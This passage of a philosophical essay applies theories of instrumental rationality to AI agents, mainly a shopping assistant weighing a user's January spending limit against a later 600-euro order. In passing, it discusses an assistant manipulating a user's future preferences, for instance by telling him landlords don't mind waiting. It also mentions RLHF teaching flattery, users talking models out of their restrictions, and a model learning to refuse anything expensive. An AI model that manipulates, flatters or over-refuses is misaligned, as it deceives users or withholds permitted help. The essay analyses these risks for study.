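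Bratman's argument also supports a separate standard only for machines that aren't reflective. He limits the authority of habits for what he calls reflective agents, who want a justification for their particular acts as well as for their rules. A Tileworld agent isn't reflective, because it can't ask why it should keep going. But a machine that could question its strategy might notice that following it was about to cause harm, and it would then face the same problem as a person. Its engineer would have to prevent it from acting on such doubts or give it the limited habits that Bratman recommends for people.

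### Adding language models

Researchers now combine this architecture with machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini report that dozens of new frameworks appear every year. In these systems, a trained model performs one or more parts of the cycle, such as turning sensor data into beliefs or helping to manage goals and intentions. Most belief-desire-intention software relies on plans that programmers wrote in advance, so a language model could help an agent in situations its programmers didn't foresee.

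Agiollo and Omicini also describe an opposite trend, which they call "eliminativism", after Alessandro Ricci and colleagues. Because language models perform so well, many developers leave out explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Agiollo and Omicini think this does little harm in simple systems but weakens the engineering of complicated ones. One advantage of the older design is that an engineer can find out why a robot ignored a request by looking up which intention blocked it.

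Zuppiroli and colleagues tried to keep such records while using language models. They defined a formal vocabulary for an agent's mental states, which lets a program answer questions such as which desire an intention fulfils and when the agent held it. They connected this vocabulary to SEMAS, a platform that runs agents, to represent the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions and track how these change. They also included it in prompts to language models and tested whether it helped the models detect logical inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. These tests measure how well a model reasons about intentions, so a model could pass them and still abandon its own plan.

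A system implements intentions in the planning sense only if the intentions it stores affect what it considers later. Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot and writes "deliver the samples by three" in its notes. If the model compares every possible errand again whenever a message arrives, the note has little effect and barely counts as an intention. If a separate program checks each proposed action against the note and blocks any that conflict, the system has something like the 1988 filter. The model might also treat the delivery as settled without such a program, but we can't tell from the note's wording whether it does.

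Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, developed numerical measures of how intentional an agent's behaviour was, to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. These measures apply to behaviour, so they don't require the agent to store intentions. Two robots can behave alike even if one follows a stored plan and the other works out its best move from scratch at every step.

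Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses the vocabulary of commitment in a theory of always-on personal assistants. He points out that having a lasting intention doesn't settle when to act on it. An assistant that notices an urgent warning from work, some messages about a school event and a health alert has to decide which to mention now and which can wait. Ferreira presents a theoretical framework, with no experimental results and no single implementation, so it gives no evidence about how well existing assistants keep their commitments.

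Researchers could adapt the Tileworld method to measure how well language-model agents keep to their plans. They would give an agent a plan, change its surroundings at different rates, and count how often it dropped the plan when nothing relevant had changed and how often it kept the plan when reconsidering would have been worth the time. Counting completed tasks would not separate these two errors. Researchers could also delete the plan from the agent's notes halfway through some of the runs. If the agent carried on as before, it was probably not relying on the written plan.

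## A shopping assistant built on each account

An assistant that acts for someone else has to keep to its own plans, as the hospital robot did, but it also has to decide what to do when that person's instructions conflict. In an invented example, a user gives a shopping assistant access to his money. In early January, he tells it to refuse any purchase above 200 euros until he has paid the rent. On the 20th, he still hasn't paid it, and he tells the assistant to buy headphones for 600 euros.

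*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar problem. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should respect what she wanted at first or what she wants now.

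### The headphones and the laptop

An assistant modelled on Smith's account estimates what the user would want if he were better informed and his desires were more coherent. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that he would regret the headphones, which counts as −300, and a 0.3 chance that he would endorse buying them, which counts as 200. Buying then scores 0.7 × (−300) + 0.3 × 200 = −150 and not buying scores 0, so the assistant refuses to buy them. If p is the chance of regret, buying scores 200 − 500p, so the assistant would buy only if p were below 0.4.

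An assistant modelled on Velleman's account predicts what would be in character and does it, so its designer has to decide whose character it should predict. This user has overridden nine of his last ten spending limits, so the assistant buys the headphones if it follows his character and refuses if it follows that of a careful assistant.

An assistant modelled on Bratman's account follows the January instruction until its stated condition is met. The user hasn't paid the rent, so the assistant refuses to make the purchase. A simpler assistant that obeys the latest order would buy the item.

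Now replace the headphones with a laptop at the same price. The user's old one has broken and he can't work without it, so the chance of regret falls to 0.1 and buying scores 0.1 × (−300) + 0.9 × 200 = 150.

| What the assistant does | Headphones | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates what the informed user would want | Refuses | Buys |
| Predicts what this user would do | Buys | Buys |
| Acts as a careful assistant would | Refuses | Asks about the limit, then probably buys |
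| Keeps the January instruction | Refuses | Refuses |
| Obeys the latest order | Buys | Buys |

An assistant that predicts the user's behaviour acts the same as one that obeys him only because he so often overrides his limits. If he nearly always cancelled such orders when reminded of his limit, the predicting assistant would refuse to buy the headphones, while the obedient one would still buy them.

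### Holding the user to his January instruction

The assistant that refuses the laptop is stricter than one built on Bratman's account would be. It treats the instruction as one of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, with no exception for emergencies. On Bratman's view, a broken laptop is new information that gives the user a good reason to reconsider his plan, but wanting headphones doesn't give him one. An assistant with something like the 1988 filter override would refuse the headphones but reconsider whether to buy the laptop.

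The assistant that keeps to his plan would make the same choice about both purchases as the one that estimates his informed desires, but they could disagree if the probabilities were different. If the chance that he would regret the headphones were only 0.3, buying them would score 200 − 500 × 0.3 = 50. The assistant that estimates his desires would then buy them, but the one that keeps to his plan would refuse, because nothing has happened since January to justify reconsidering the plan.

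Following the instruction literally also leaves a loophole. The user could order four cheaper pairs of headphones at 150 euros each and spend the same 600 euros without breaking his limit. To catch this, the assistant would need a record of the limit's purpose and a way to judge whether each purchase defeats it.

Some existing tools already hold people to earlier decisions. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes "commitment interfaces", in which a user sets a goal for using an app less and the tool enforces it later, when the user may no longer feel like keeping to it. Designers of these tools struggle to find the right level of strictness. If the shopping assistant lets the user cancel his limit with one tap, it gives him little protection. But if he can't cancel it at all, he isn't governing himself, because the assistant is restraining him as the ropes restrained Ulysses at the mast.

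One compromise would let the user cancel his limit at any time but delay the change until the next morning. A passing urge like the pianist's might have faded by then, but a real change of plan would not have. However, if he needed the laptop, he could lose a day's work to the delay.

Obeying the latest order avoids these problems and leaves the user in charge of his own money. But he can no longer use the assistant to limit himself, since any order above 200 euros would cancel the limit.

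### Working out his goal from what he does

The assistance game is one of several methods engineers have for estimating what someone wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what determines that reward, so the robot has to learn this from what the human does. If the robot sees him making coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for him rather than to want coffee for itself. This resembles Smith's preference for advice over imitation, since the robot promotes what is good for the human without copying his desires.

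*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in such games, the robot keeps a probability for each goal the human might have and updates it after each action the human takes. Suppose the user cares more about either the rent or the headphones. After his January instruction, the assistant puts the odds at 7 to 1 that he cares more about the rent. It assumes that he would certainly place this order if he cared more about the headphones, and that he would have a one in three chance of placing it if he cared more about the rent, because he is sometimes impulsive. His order changes the odds to 7 × ⅓ = 7/3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.7 that he cares more about the rent and would regret the purchase.

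The result depends heavily on how impulsive the assistant assumes the user is. If it assumed that someone who cared more about the rent would place such an order only once in 70 times, the odds of regret would be 7 × 1/70 = 0.1 to 1. The chance of regret would fall to about 0.09, and buying would score about 155. The same order would then be strong evidence that he had wanted the headphones all along. The assistant therefore needs a theory of when the user acts against what he would want on reflection before it can infer those wants from his orders.

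An assistant in this kind of game also has a reason to ask questions. If the user could say truthfully whether he would regret the headphones, the assistant would buy them only if he said he wouldn't. Asking first would then have an expected score of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 0 = 60, compared with 0 for refusing outright. But if he is in the mood to buy, he may say that he won't regret it whether or not he will. The assistant then learns nothing from his answer, and it would do better to ask him in the morning.

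*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Training a model to give highly rated single responses makes it less likely to ask what the user meant.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The assistant wasn't told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house designs its partner was trying to build. Its first partner was a program that imitated human builders. Working alone, the program completed 70.8 per cent of a house and placed or broke blocks 200 times. With the assistant, it completed 79.8 per cent and needed only 158 of these actions. Human players also needed significantly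 fewer actions with the assistant's help. In one example, the assistant built a wall too high, then removed the extra blocks after the player broke one of them.

These results show that a program can infer a complicated goal from someone's behaviour, but a Minecraft player knows from the start which house he is supposed to build. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition also assumes that the human knows his goal and that it never changes. The shopping assistant can't rely on either assumption.

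### What the informed user would say about being refused

Smith would also object to measuring what the ideal self wants by forecasting regret. The user might regret the headphones in February only because a friend laughed at them, or never regret them because he never thinks about the rent again. What he would want if fully rational depends on whether his desires could survive reasoned criticism, and regret is imperfect evidence of that.

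The assistant also has to distinguish between what his ideal self would want him to buy and what it would want the assistant to do. Suppose being refused by his own software would make him so angry, and so unlikely to trust it again, that refusing scored −200. Buying would score −150, so his ideal self would want the assistant to buy the headphones, even though it would rather he didn't want them. The pianist's adviser reasoned the same way about the tension of resisting the wine.

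If Smith's later argument succeeds, effects on other people matter too. A flatmate might have to cover the missing rent, which would give the user a reason not to buy the headphones even if he would never regret buying them. An assistance game counts the flatmate's trouble only if the user cares about it. A designer who follows Smith's later account would have to add that trouble separately.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar approach on a much larger scale. A very powerful AI would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. This condition is close to Smith's 1994 convergence requirement and faces the same difficulty. Like Shinger and Shcanlon, people might make their views fully coherent and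 still disagree, which would leave the AI with little to act on.

Carroll and colleagues call Yudkowsky's proposal a "privileged reward", because it evaluates everything by a single set of preferences that someone has chosen as the right one. They see nothing wrong with this if it leads to good behaviour, but they point out that choosing the right set requires a moral judgement. For the shopping assistant, someone has to decide which of the user's errors and impulses to correct before asking what he would want.

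### When the user has changed his mind

So far, the assistant has treated the January instruction and the later order as evidence of a single underlying goal. But the user may have come to care less about paying on time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that asking what people would prefer with more information helps when they are mistaken about the facts. Asking this doesn't settle how to help someone whose informed preferences change over time.

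Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences an assistant should serve. The options include the person's preferences at the start, at each moment, and at the end. Suppose the user would have scored the purchase at −300 in January and scores it at 200 on the 20th. In February he will either regret it or endorse it, with the same chances as before. An assistant that serves his January preferences refuses to buy. One that serves his preferences on the 20th buys. One that serves his February preferences expects a score of −150 and refuses, unless it can change what he will think by then.

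That assistant might buy the headphones and then spend weeks telling him that landlords don't mind waiting. If this lowered the chance of regret to 0.2, the purchase would score 0.2 × (−300) + 0.8 × 200 = 100. Carroll and colleagues describe the same danger in Alice's case. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

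Smith can reasonably reply that if the user stops regretting the purchase because he believes something false about landlords, his new attitude doesn't show what he would want with full information. But Smith's test is harder to apply when the assistant changes what someone cares about without telling him anything false. The user could become devoted to expensive audio equipment after a month of accurate recommendations, and his new desires might be perfectly coherent.

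Serving a person's earlier preferences isn't always safer. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which an assistant may act only if every set of preferences the person might come to have ranks the result at least as high as the result of doing nothing. The headphones fail because the January user objects to them. The laptop passes if he would have agreed in January that he couldn't do without one. But in many situations, whatever the assistant did, some version of him would object, so the rule would prevent it from acting at all. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight approaches either risks influencing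 people in ways it shouldn't or is too cautious.

A change of preference may also be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, and others to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection, but not from tiredness or inattention.

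The participants had no money at stake and weren't resisting temptation, so we can infer little from the percentages about how people choose headphones. But if people give unstable answers even to serious questions they have time to consider, an assistant shouldn't assume that someone's latest choice is their considered view.

Researchers are also trying to detect real changes faster. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring a person's current preferences from a few recent choices and how long each took, instead of retraining the model every time those preferences change. A quick choice may indicate a stronger preference than a hesitant one. But if the user orders the headphones within seconds, that may show only that he wants them badly at the moment.

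Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, what they call identity, and abstract values. They argue that AI systems help shape all of these, so designers should consider how a system changes people's preferences as well as whether it satisfies them. If an assistant always lets the user exceed his limits, he may learn that they mean nothing. Enforcing them may help him become someone who keeps them.

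Kanwal and Tran put plans and people's ideas of who they are in the same layer, since both persist and guide behaviour. The shopping assistant has to treat them separately. The user plans to pay the rent first but knows he is the kind of person who breaks such plans, so an assistant that acted on the whole layer would get two conflicting answers.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, offers one way to build an assistant that acts in character. An active inference agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. It stores its preferences as probabilities, as if it expected to observe what it prefers, and acts to make its observations match them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using the theory to study how much agency an AI system has.

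The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts:

expected free energy = mismatch with preferences − expected information gain

The mismatch is the average of −log₂ P(o) over the observations o that the agent thinks the action may lead to, where P(o) is the probability of o under the agent's preferences. The value of −log₂ P(o) is 0.15 bits when P(o) is 0.9 and 3.32 bits when P(o) is 0.1. The expected information gain, also measured in bits, is how much the agent expects the action to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. Subtracting it makes informative actions more attractive.

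Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze that has cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. An agent that goes to either side has to stay there, but it can first visit a cue that shows which side has the cheese. The two arrangements are equally likely, so the cue provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. Their agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will help it reach the cheese later. It visits the cue anyway, because it rates actions partly by the information they provide.

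Suppose the shopping assistant's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to observing that the user stays within his limit and 0.1 to observing that he goes over it. Buying the headphones then scores 3.32 and refusing scores 0.15. The assistant could also ask a question that would settle whether he will regret buying them. If the chance of regret is 0.7, the answer provides 0.88 bits of information. The user stays within his limit while the assistant waits for the answer, so asking scores 0.15 − 0.88 = −0.73. The assistant chooses the option with the lowest score, so it asks.

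If the designer swaps the two probabilities to match the user's own habits, buying scores 0.15, refusing 3.32, and asking 3.32 − 0.88 = 2.44. Buying has the lowest score, so the assistant buys without asking. The theory shows how an assistant with either character should act, but the designer has to choose the character.

Wilson and colleagues present the theory as a formal version of the belief-desire view that Davidson defended, with preferences in place of desires. The theory also looks like Velleman's account because the agent tends to make its own expectations come true, but nothing in the formula corresponds to the aim of self-understanding that Velleman adds to desire and belief. The information gain concerns the state of the world, such as where the cheese is or whether the user will regret his purchase, and it could be high even if the agent had no idea why it was acting.

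Wilson and colleagues say that such agents are explainable, because an observer can inspect the beliefs and preferences that led to an action. An engineer could look up the 0.9 to find out why the assistant refused the headphones. But for Velleman, the action has to make sense to the agent, so it can be a mistake even if an engineer can explain it.

They also measure how much control an agent has over what it will observe, which they call empowerment. In the maze, empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits after the agent visits the cue, because the agent can then bring about three different results instead of two. They argue that outside restrictions work less well on agents with more control, so people will have to govern these agents by influencing their preferences. An agent with three actions in a toy maze is weak evidence for this broad claim. If the claim is right, the choice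 between the user's habits and a careful assistant's matters even more.

### What an assistant such as this one would do

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) suggests another way to act in character. It starts from the idea that people often decide what to do by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. A language model can answer these questions in turn, using relevant memories, and a program can then carry out the action given in the last answer.

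In their example, the model receives the information that Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. Asked what Alice will do next, it predicts that she will eat the apple. If the model is playing Alice, that prediction becomes her decision. If it also receives a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, it is more likely to predict that she will eat the banana.

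The shopping assistant could work the same way. If its program retrieved the January instruction, the model would probably predict that a careful assistant refuses the headphones. If the program retrieved only the user's complaint from the last time the assistant refused an order, the model might predict that the assistant apologises and buys them. A small change in what the program retrieves could therefore reverse the decision, even though the assistant's character is the same.

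Leibo and colleagues prefer appropriateness to alignment as a goal for AI. They think alignment usually means getting an AI system to share the goals of the person it serves. But societies function even though their members disagree about goals. Shared standards of conduct help people live together, and people maintain those standards by approving or disapproving of what others do. These standards vary with the role. A debt counsellor's assistant should probably mention the rent, whereas customers may expect an electronics shop's assistant to sell them what they ask for.

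Social standards therefore don't determine which role the user's assistant should play, and some roles serve him badly. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards can keep bad behaviour in place. If everyone expected shops to sell expensive goods to people who couldn't pay their rent, selling him the headphones would be appropriate in Leibo and colleagues' sense. Smith could still object that the user's ideal self would want something else.

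The theory is closer to Velleman's, which also compares social life to improvising actors. But for Velleman, an expectation can only strengthen a motive the person already has. In Leibo and colleagues' model, the prediction alone determines the action. If the model predicted that Alice would dance on the table, she would dance, even if nothing in her memory made her want to.

Leibo and colleagues offer this as a useful model of human decisions and don't claim to describe what people are really like. But an engineer could build an AI system that works exactly as the model describes.

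### Written and trained characters

Experiments with simulated people show that a written character can shape behaviour over time. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting a language model to a memory and a planning program. Each agent lived in a simulated town called Smallville and had a short written biography that gave its job, relationships and goals. The program recorded what each agent observed, used the model to draw general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships, and made a plan for each day.

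One agent's biography included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most philosophical theories, a sentence that affects behaviour in this way counts as a desire, so such agents can have desires even if they aren't conscious.

If so, these agents differ from the people Velleman describes, whose desires are separate from their beliefs about what they will do. A lazy person, for example, can't make himself love hard work just by writing in his diary that he does. In the Smallville agent, a single sentence can both describe the agent and move it to act. If the program uses the sentence "you want to give a party" when it plans, then writing that sentence makes it true.

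The party planner's success doesn't show how well an agent keeps to a written character when someone argues against that character, because the planner wasn't under pressure to give up its party. A shopping assistant described as careful has to stay careful while its user insists on the headphones. Leibo and colleagues think language models often fail by forgetting their assigned part, for example when users talk them into ignoring their restrictions. The Smallville agents also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so newer models might keep to a part better or worse.

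Developers can also train a character into the model itself, but they may not get the one they intended. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages models from asking questions. If so, it makes an assistant less likely to check whether the user's limit was meant to cover a laptop. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on people's judgements of finished responses may also teach models to flatter, since flattery can win approval. A model trained to respect spending limits might pick up a cruder habit, as Llama may have done in the shutdown experiments, and refuse anything expensive, including the laptop.

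To find out which character an assistant has, a developer could word the headphones and laptop cases in many different ways and compare what the assistant says it would do with what it does when it controls real money. The developer could also remove the description of a careful assistant from half the trials to see whether the description changes the assistant's choices.

An assistant that draws conclusions about itself, as the Smallville agents do, could also change its character over time. Suppose it gives in about the headphones, and its program records that it lets this user exceed his limits when he insists. In February the program retrieves that sentence, the model predicts that such an assistant gives in, and the program records another exception. After a few months, giving in would be its most predictable response, much as another glass of wine was for the pianist after two hundred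 lapses.

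## Whether instrumental rationality is one thing

An engineer who builds a shopping assistant has to choose a standard of instrumental rationality for it, and what the assistant buys depends on that choice. Assistants built to the standards of Smith, Velleman and Bratman would differ in what they buy more often than people who follow those philosophers would.

| Case | What the accounts recommend | Conflict |
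|---|---|---|
| Mary's life jacket | Smith: give it up. Velleman: keep it. Bratman: she may drop her selfish policy and give it up | Strong between Smith and Velleman, if ideal agents must care about others; weak with Bratman |
| The cautious man's jump | Velleman may favour it; the others needn't forbid it | Weak at most |
| Joy's place at graduate school | All three can support going | Only apparent, unless her ideal self would prefer a secure job; then weak |
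| The toxin | Smith and Bratman: don't drink. Velleman: probably the same | Only apparent |
| The pianist who always gives in | Smith: refuse the wine. Velleman: drink it. Bratman: refusing can be rational | Strong between Smith and Velleman, if his ideal self would want him to refuse; weak with Bratman |
| Sartre's student, if he is fickle | Velleman: switch. Smith: he may switch. Bratman: better not to | Weak |
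| The professor's answer to the editor | All three can support declining | Only apparent |
| Whether the professor should reform | Smith: yes, if others depend on him. Velleman: perhaps not | Strong on the same condition as Mary's case |

All the strong conflicts are between Smith's theory and Velleman's, and each concerns someone whose bad trait makes perfect sense to them. Bratman's theory avoids these conflicts because people can usually satisfy its norms by changing their plans.

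Only one of these accounts may be right, they may answer different questions, or a single theory may be able to combine them. Mosdell rejects the idea of a single theory and concludes that instrumental rationality is not one thing.

### Whether norms on plans come from norms on belief

Bratman and Velleman disagree about why a person's intentions should fit together. Velleman treats an intention as a belief about what one will do, a view called cognitivism. On this view, the translator who intends to deliver her manuscript on Saturday believes that she will deliver it. She also believes that she won't deliver it unless she works tonight. These beliefs obviously imply that she will work tonight, so she has missed something if she doesn't conclude that she will. If she does conclude it, and the conclusion helps bring her to her desk, she intends to work. Similarly, someone who intends to spend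 August in Norway and also in Greece believes two things that can't both be true. Bratman's norms of consistency and means-end coherence would then just be norms of belief, applied to beliefs about oneself.

Bratman replies that people can intend things without believing they will do them. In his example, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows he tends to cycle straight past it, so he doesn't believe he will stop. It would still be a mistake for him to make another plan that rules out stopping, and a norm against contradictory beliefs can't explain why.

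The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that examples like this involve partial belief. They also describe a view that links intentions to beliefs without treating intentions as beliefs, on which intending to do something entails or presupposes believing that one will do it. Clark defends a view of this kind in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, arguing that anyone who intends something has the belief, but that the belief is not part of the intention. The man on the bicycle is as much a problem for Clark as for Velleman, since the man seems to have the intention without the belief.

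Another difficulty in the notes is the lottery paradox. Someone can reasonably believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, without believing that they will all lose. The same can happen with plans. A woman with thirty errands this month may be 97 per cent sure of doing each one. If the risks are independent, her chance of doing all thirty is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent, so she can believe of each errand that she will do it and still doubt that she will do them all. If people needn't believe that all their beliefs are true, a norm on belief can't explain why their plans must combine into a consistent whole. But the woman's plans are also a problem for Bratman's consistency norm, and he allows exceptions to it for such cases.

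People also resolve conflicts between beliefs differently from conflicts between plans. Someone whose beliefs contradict each other should give up the one with less evidence, but if she has planned conflicting trips to Norway and Greece, she can cancel whichever she would enjoy less. Velleman can explain this difference because a self-fulfilling belief creates evidence for itself. If she expects to go to Norway, she will probably go, so she can choose between the two expectations by asking which trip she prefers.

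Even if every incoherent planner also had incoherent beliefs, those beliefs might not explain what is wrong with the planning. Similarly, a bigamist usually has to lie to a registrar, but the lie doesn't explain what is wrong with bigamy.

Bratman first explained intentions by their usefulness, since they let people settle matters ahead of time and get more of what they want in the long run. According to *Two teleological creation myths*, Velleman in turn found three main problems with this explanation in 2007, one of which concerns the intention a person has at the moment of acting. By Friday evening, the translator has already had the benefit of deciding early, so it is unclear why she needs a further intention to sit down and start work. Velleman's own account has less difficulty here because, as Luca Ferrero explains, it holds that an intention adds a motive for doing what one expects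 to do, and this works the same way whether the action is due now or next month.

Bratman has since added self-governance to his explanation. The *Metapsychology* reviewer of his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* finds little fault with his account of self-governance but doesn't see why the explanation needed more than usefulness.

Settling this dispute would change few of the verdicts in the table. If Velleman is right, the translator should still take the means to her ends, and Mary can still keep her jacket without contradicting herself. The fickle student is an exception. Each time he changes his mind, he also changes his belief about where he will be next month, so his beliefs stay consistent. Norms on belief don't require him to stick with his first decision, so if all planning norms came from belief, Bratman could no longer object to the student's travelling back and forth.

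### Two linked video games

Smith is mainly concerned with what there is reason to do, and Bratman with which attitudes a person can coherently hold together. Velleman starts from what makes behaviour an action. Some of the apparent conflicts between them come from treating their answers to these different questions as competing answers to the same question.

In his 1987 book on intention, Bratman described an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once. In each game, he steers a missile towards a target and wins a prize if he hits it. He knows that he can't hit both targets, because the games are linked and will both shut down if he is about to do so.

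Suppose the man has a 0.4 chance of winning if he concentrates on one game, and a 0.3 chance in each game if he plays both. He can't win both, so playing both gives him a 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 chance of a prize, and he should play both. But if he intended to hit each target, he would have two plans that he knows can't both succeed. Bratman concludes that the man tries to hit each target without intending to hit either. If he hits the left one, he does so intentionally, because he was aiming at it and hit it through skill.

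Smith and Velleman have no reason to object to how he plays. His ideal self would want him to have the better chance of a prize. He can coherently want to hit each target, just as a person can want both holidays. He also understands why he has a hand on each machine. Velleman would deny that he intends to hit both targets, since he can't believe that he will. The example therefore raises a question about which attitudes he can rationally have, not about how he should play. The dispute over the toxin at midnight was similar, because Smith's account gave the woman a reason to get an intention that Bratman thought she couldn't rationally form by deliberating.

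Several philosophers separate coherence from reasons in general. John Broome distinguishes what rationality requires of a person from what she has reason to do. Alex Worsnip argues that coherence and responsiveness to reasons are distinct kinds of rationality. On a view like Worsnip's, Mary could be perfectly coherent in keeping her jacket and still fail to respond to a strong reason to give it away.

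Niko Kolodny thinks coherence matters less than it seems to. He argues that when a person's attitudes clash, at least one of them lacks adequate support from her reasons, and that the fault is this lack of support rather than the clash itself. If the translator intends to deliver the manuscript but doesn't intend to work, either she has good reason to work and is ignoring it, or she has no good reason to deliver the manuscript. Kolodny defends this view in *The Myth of Practical Consistency*, and Joseph Raz defends a similar one in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. If they are right, Bratman's norms don't answer a separate question about coherence, and any authority the norms seem to have comes from reasons.

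Bratman wants to show that a planning agent has a reason to be coherent, based on her end of governing her own life. He admits that an end's value doesn't by itself put rational pressure on people to adopt it, because there are more good things than anyone has time to pursue. So he has to show that people who can plan and govern their lives over time are under rational pressure to adopt this end in particular, not just that self-governance is valuable. If he can't, his norms still describe which attitudes fit together, but a person could reasonably ask why she should care.

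Velleman is harder to confine to his own question, because he uses his answer to settle what people have reason to do. He claims that if action aims at making sense, the best action is the one that makes the most sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports Paul Katsafanas's objection to this step, which is that Velleman hasn't shown that action aims at more self-understanding rather than less. Without showing this, Velleman can't explain how someone could have more reason to do one thing than another.

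If Katsafanas is right, the aim of making sense may work as a minimum standard. The pianist who always gives in finds it easier to make sense of drinking the wine than of refusing it, but his desire to play well gives him a motive to refuse. If he manages to refuse, he has acted. Velleman's account would no longer forbid him to refuse, and its strong conflict with Smith's account would disappear. Mary's case is harder because she has no motive for giving up her jacket. On the minimum standard, she couldn't give it up as a full action until she found one. But Velleman's account would only describe what she can do as an agent, and wouldn't rank keeping the jacket above coming to care about her neighbour.

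Velleman would probably reject this limit, since he wants an account of reasons as well as of action. If he keeps the claim that people should do what makes most sense, he and Smith disagree about what Mary should do, and at most one of them is right.

### Following one's own best advice

A theory that combined the accounts would also remove the conflict, if one is possible. Mosdell thinks Bratman's account is the most promising place to start, because a self-governing policy can have almost any content. For example, a person could have a policy of doing what her ideal self would want, or of acting only on desires she understands.

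Mosdell argues that neither a policy of acting on self-understanding nor a policy of following one's ideal self would work. If someone adopted both, the policies would sometimes conflict, and she would no longer be satisfied with her policies in Bratman's sense. He thinks each policy also fails on its own. The first would support spontaneous choices that clash with her other policies, and it couldn't support continuing a tradition she doesn't want to continue. The second, in his view, amounts to pretending to be a perfect agent, which no human being can be. It would also make her look both inward to the policies that hold her life together and outward to a purely rational agent.

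The charge of pretence doesn't apply to Smith's advice model. The angry squash player who leaves the court on his ideal self's advice isn't pretending to be calm. A policy of following such advice is no stranger than a policy of following a doctor's. A patient can be committed to following advice that comes from someone else without being in conflict with herself. The ideal adviser also starts from the person's own desires, unless Smith requires all ideal agents to converge.

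The danger of conflicting policies is more serious, but a person can avoid it by ranking them. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, points out that the policies Bratman describes can put one kind of consideration ahead of another without giving either a numerical weight. He also imagines a hiring committee that gives great weight to an applicant's field and considers affirmative action only to break ties. Someone could likewise adopt this rule:

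1. Rule out anything that your ideal self would want you not to do.
2. If several options remain, keep to your existing plan unless you have good reason to reconsider it.
3. If you have no plan, do what makes the most sense to you.

The rule is consistent, and it gives an answer in most of the cases. On the assumptions in the table, it requires Mary to hand over the jacket and the pianist to refuse the wine. Once Sartre's student has decided to stay with his mother, it requires him not to leave without a good reason.

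But it settles every strong conflict in Smith's favour only because his test comes first. If the third step came first, Mary would keep her jacket and the pianist would drink. The three steps can go in six orders, and the idea of combining the accounts gives no reason to prefer any of them. Anyone who claims that Smith's test should come first still has to defend it against Velleman's, just as they would without the merger.

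A selfish person might also be unable to make such a policy her own. Millgram describes universities where an honour code obliges lecturers to treat every student as honest. A lecturer may follow the code scrupulously while feeling sure that a particular student has cheated. Her policy controls what she does without expressing what she thinks. As Millgram reads Bratman, a policy is a person's own only if convenience isn't her sole reason for holding it. If Mary followed her ideal self's advice only to keep up appearances, her policy of following it wouldn't be her own either.

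Smith's account may be a better place to start than Bratman's. The adviser in Smith's account already considers a person's actual circumstances, including her plans and habits. Suppose a student's present course is worth 10 to her and another course would be worth 12, but switching would waste work and let down friends, a combined loss of 3. Switching is then worth 12 − 3 = 9, which is less than 10, so the adviser would want her to stay. The adviser could likewise count the distress of being unable to understand oneself as a loss.

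This combination gives plans and self-understanding some influence on every decision, but it takes away the special roles Bratman and Velleman gave them. Bratman wants a plan to settle a question so that the person can stop weighing, rather than be one more item to weigh. For Velleman, self-understanding is what makes someone an agent, so it can't be merely one of the things she cares about.

### The cleaner, the artist and the family recipe

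Mosdell also argues that people need all three accounts, because each deals with a practical problem that the others can't.

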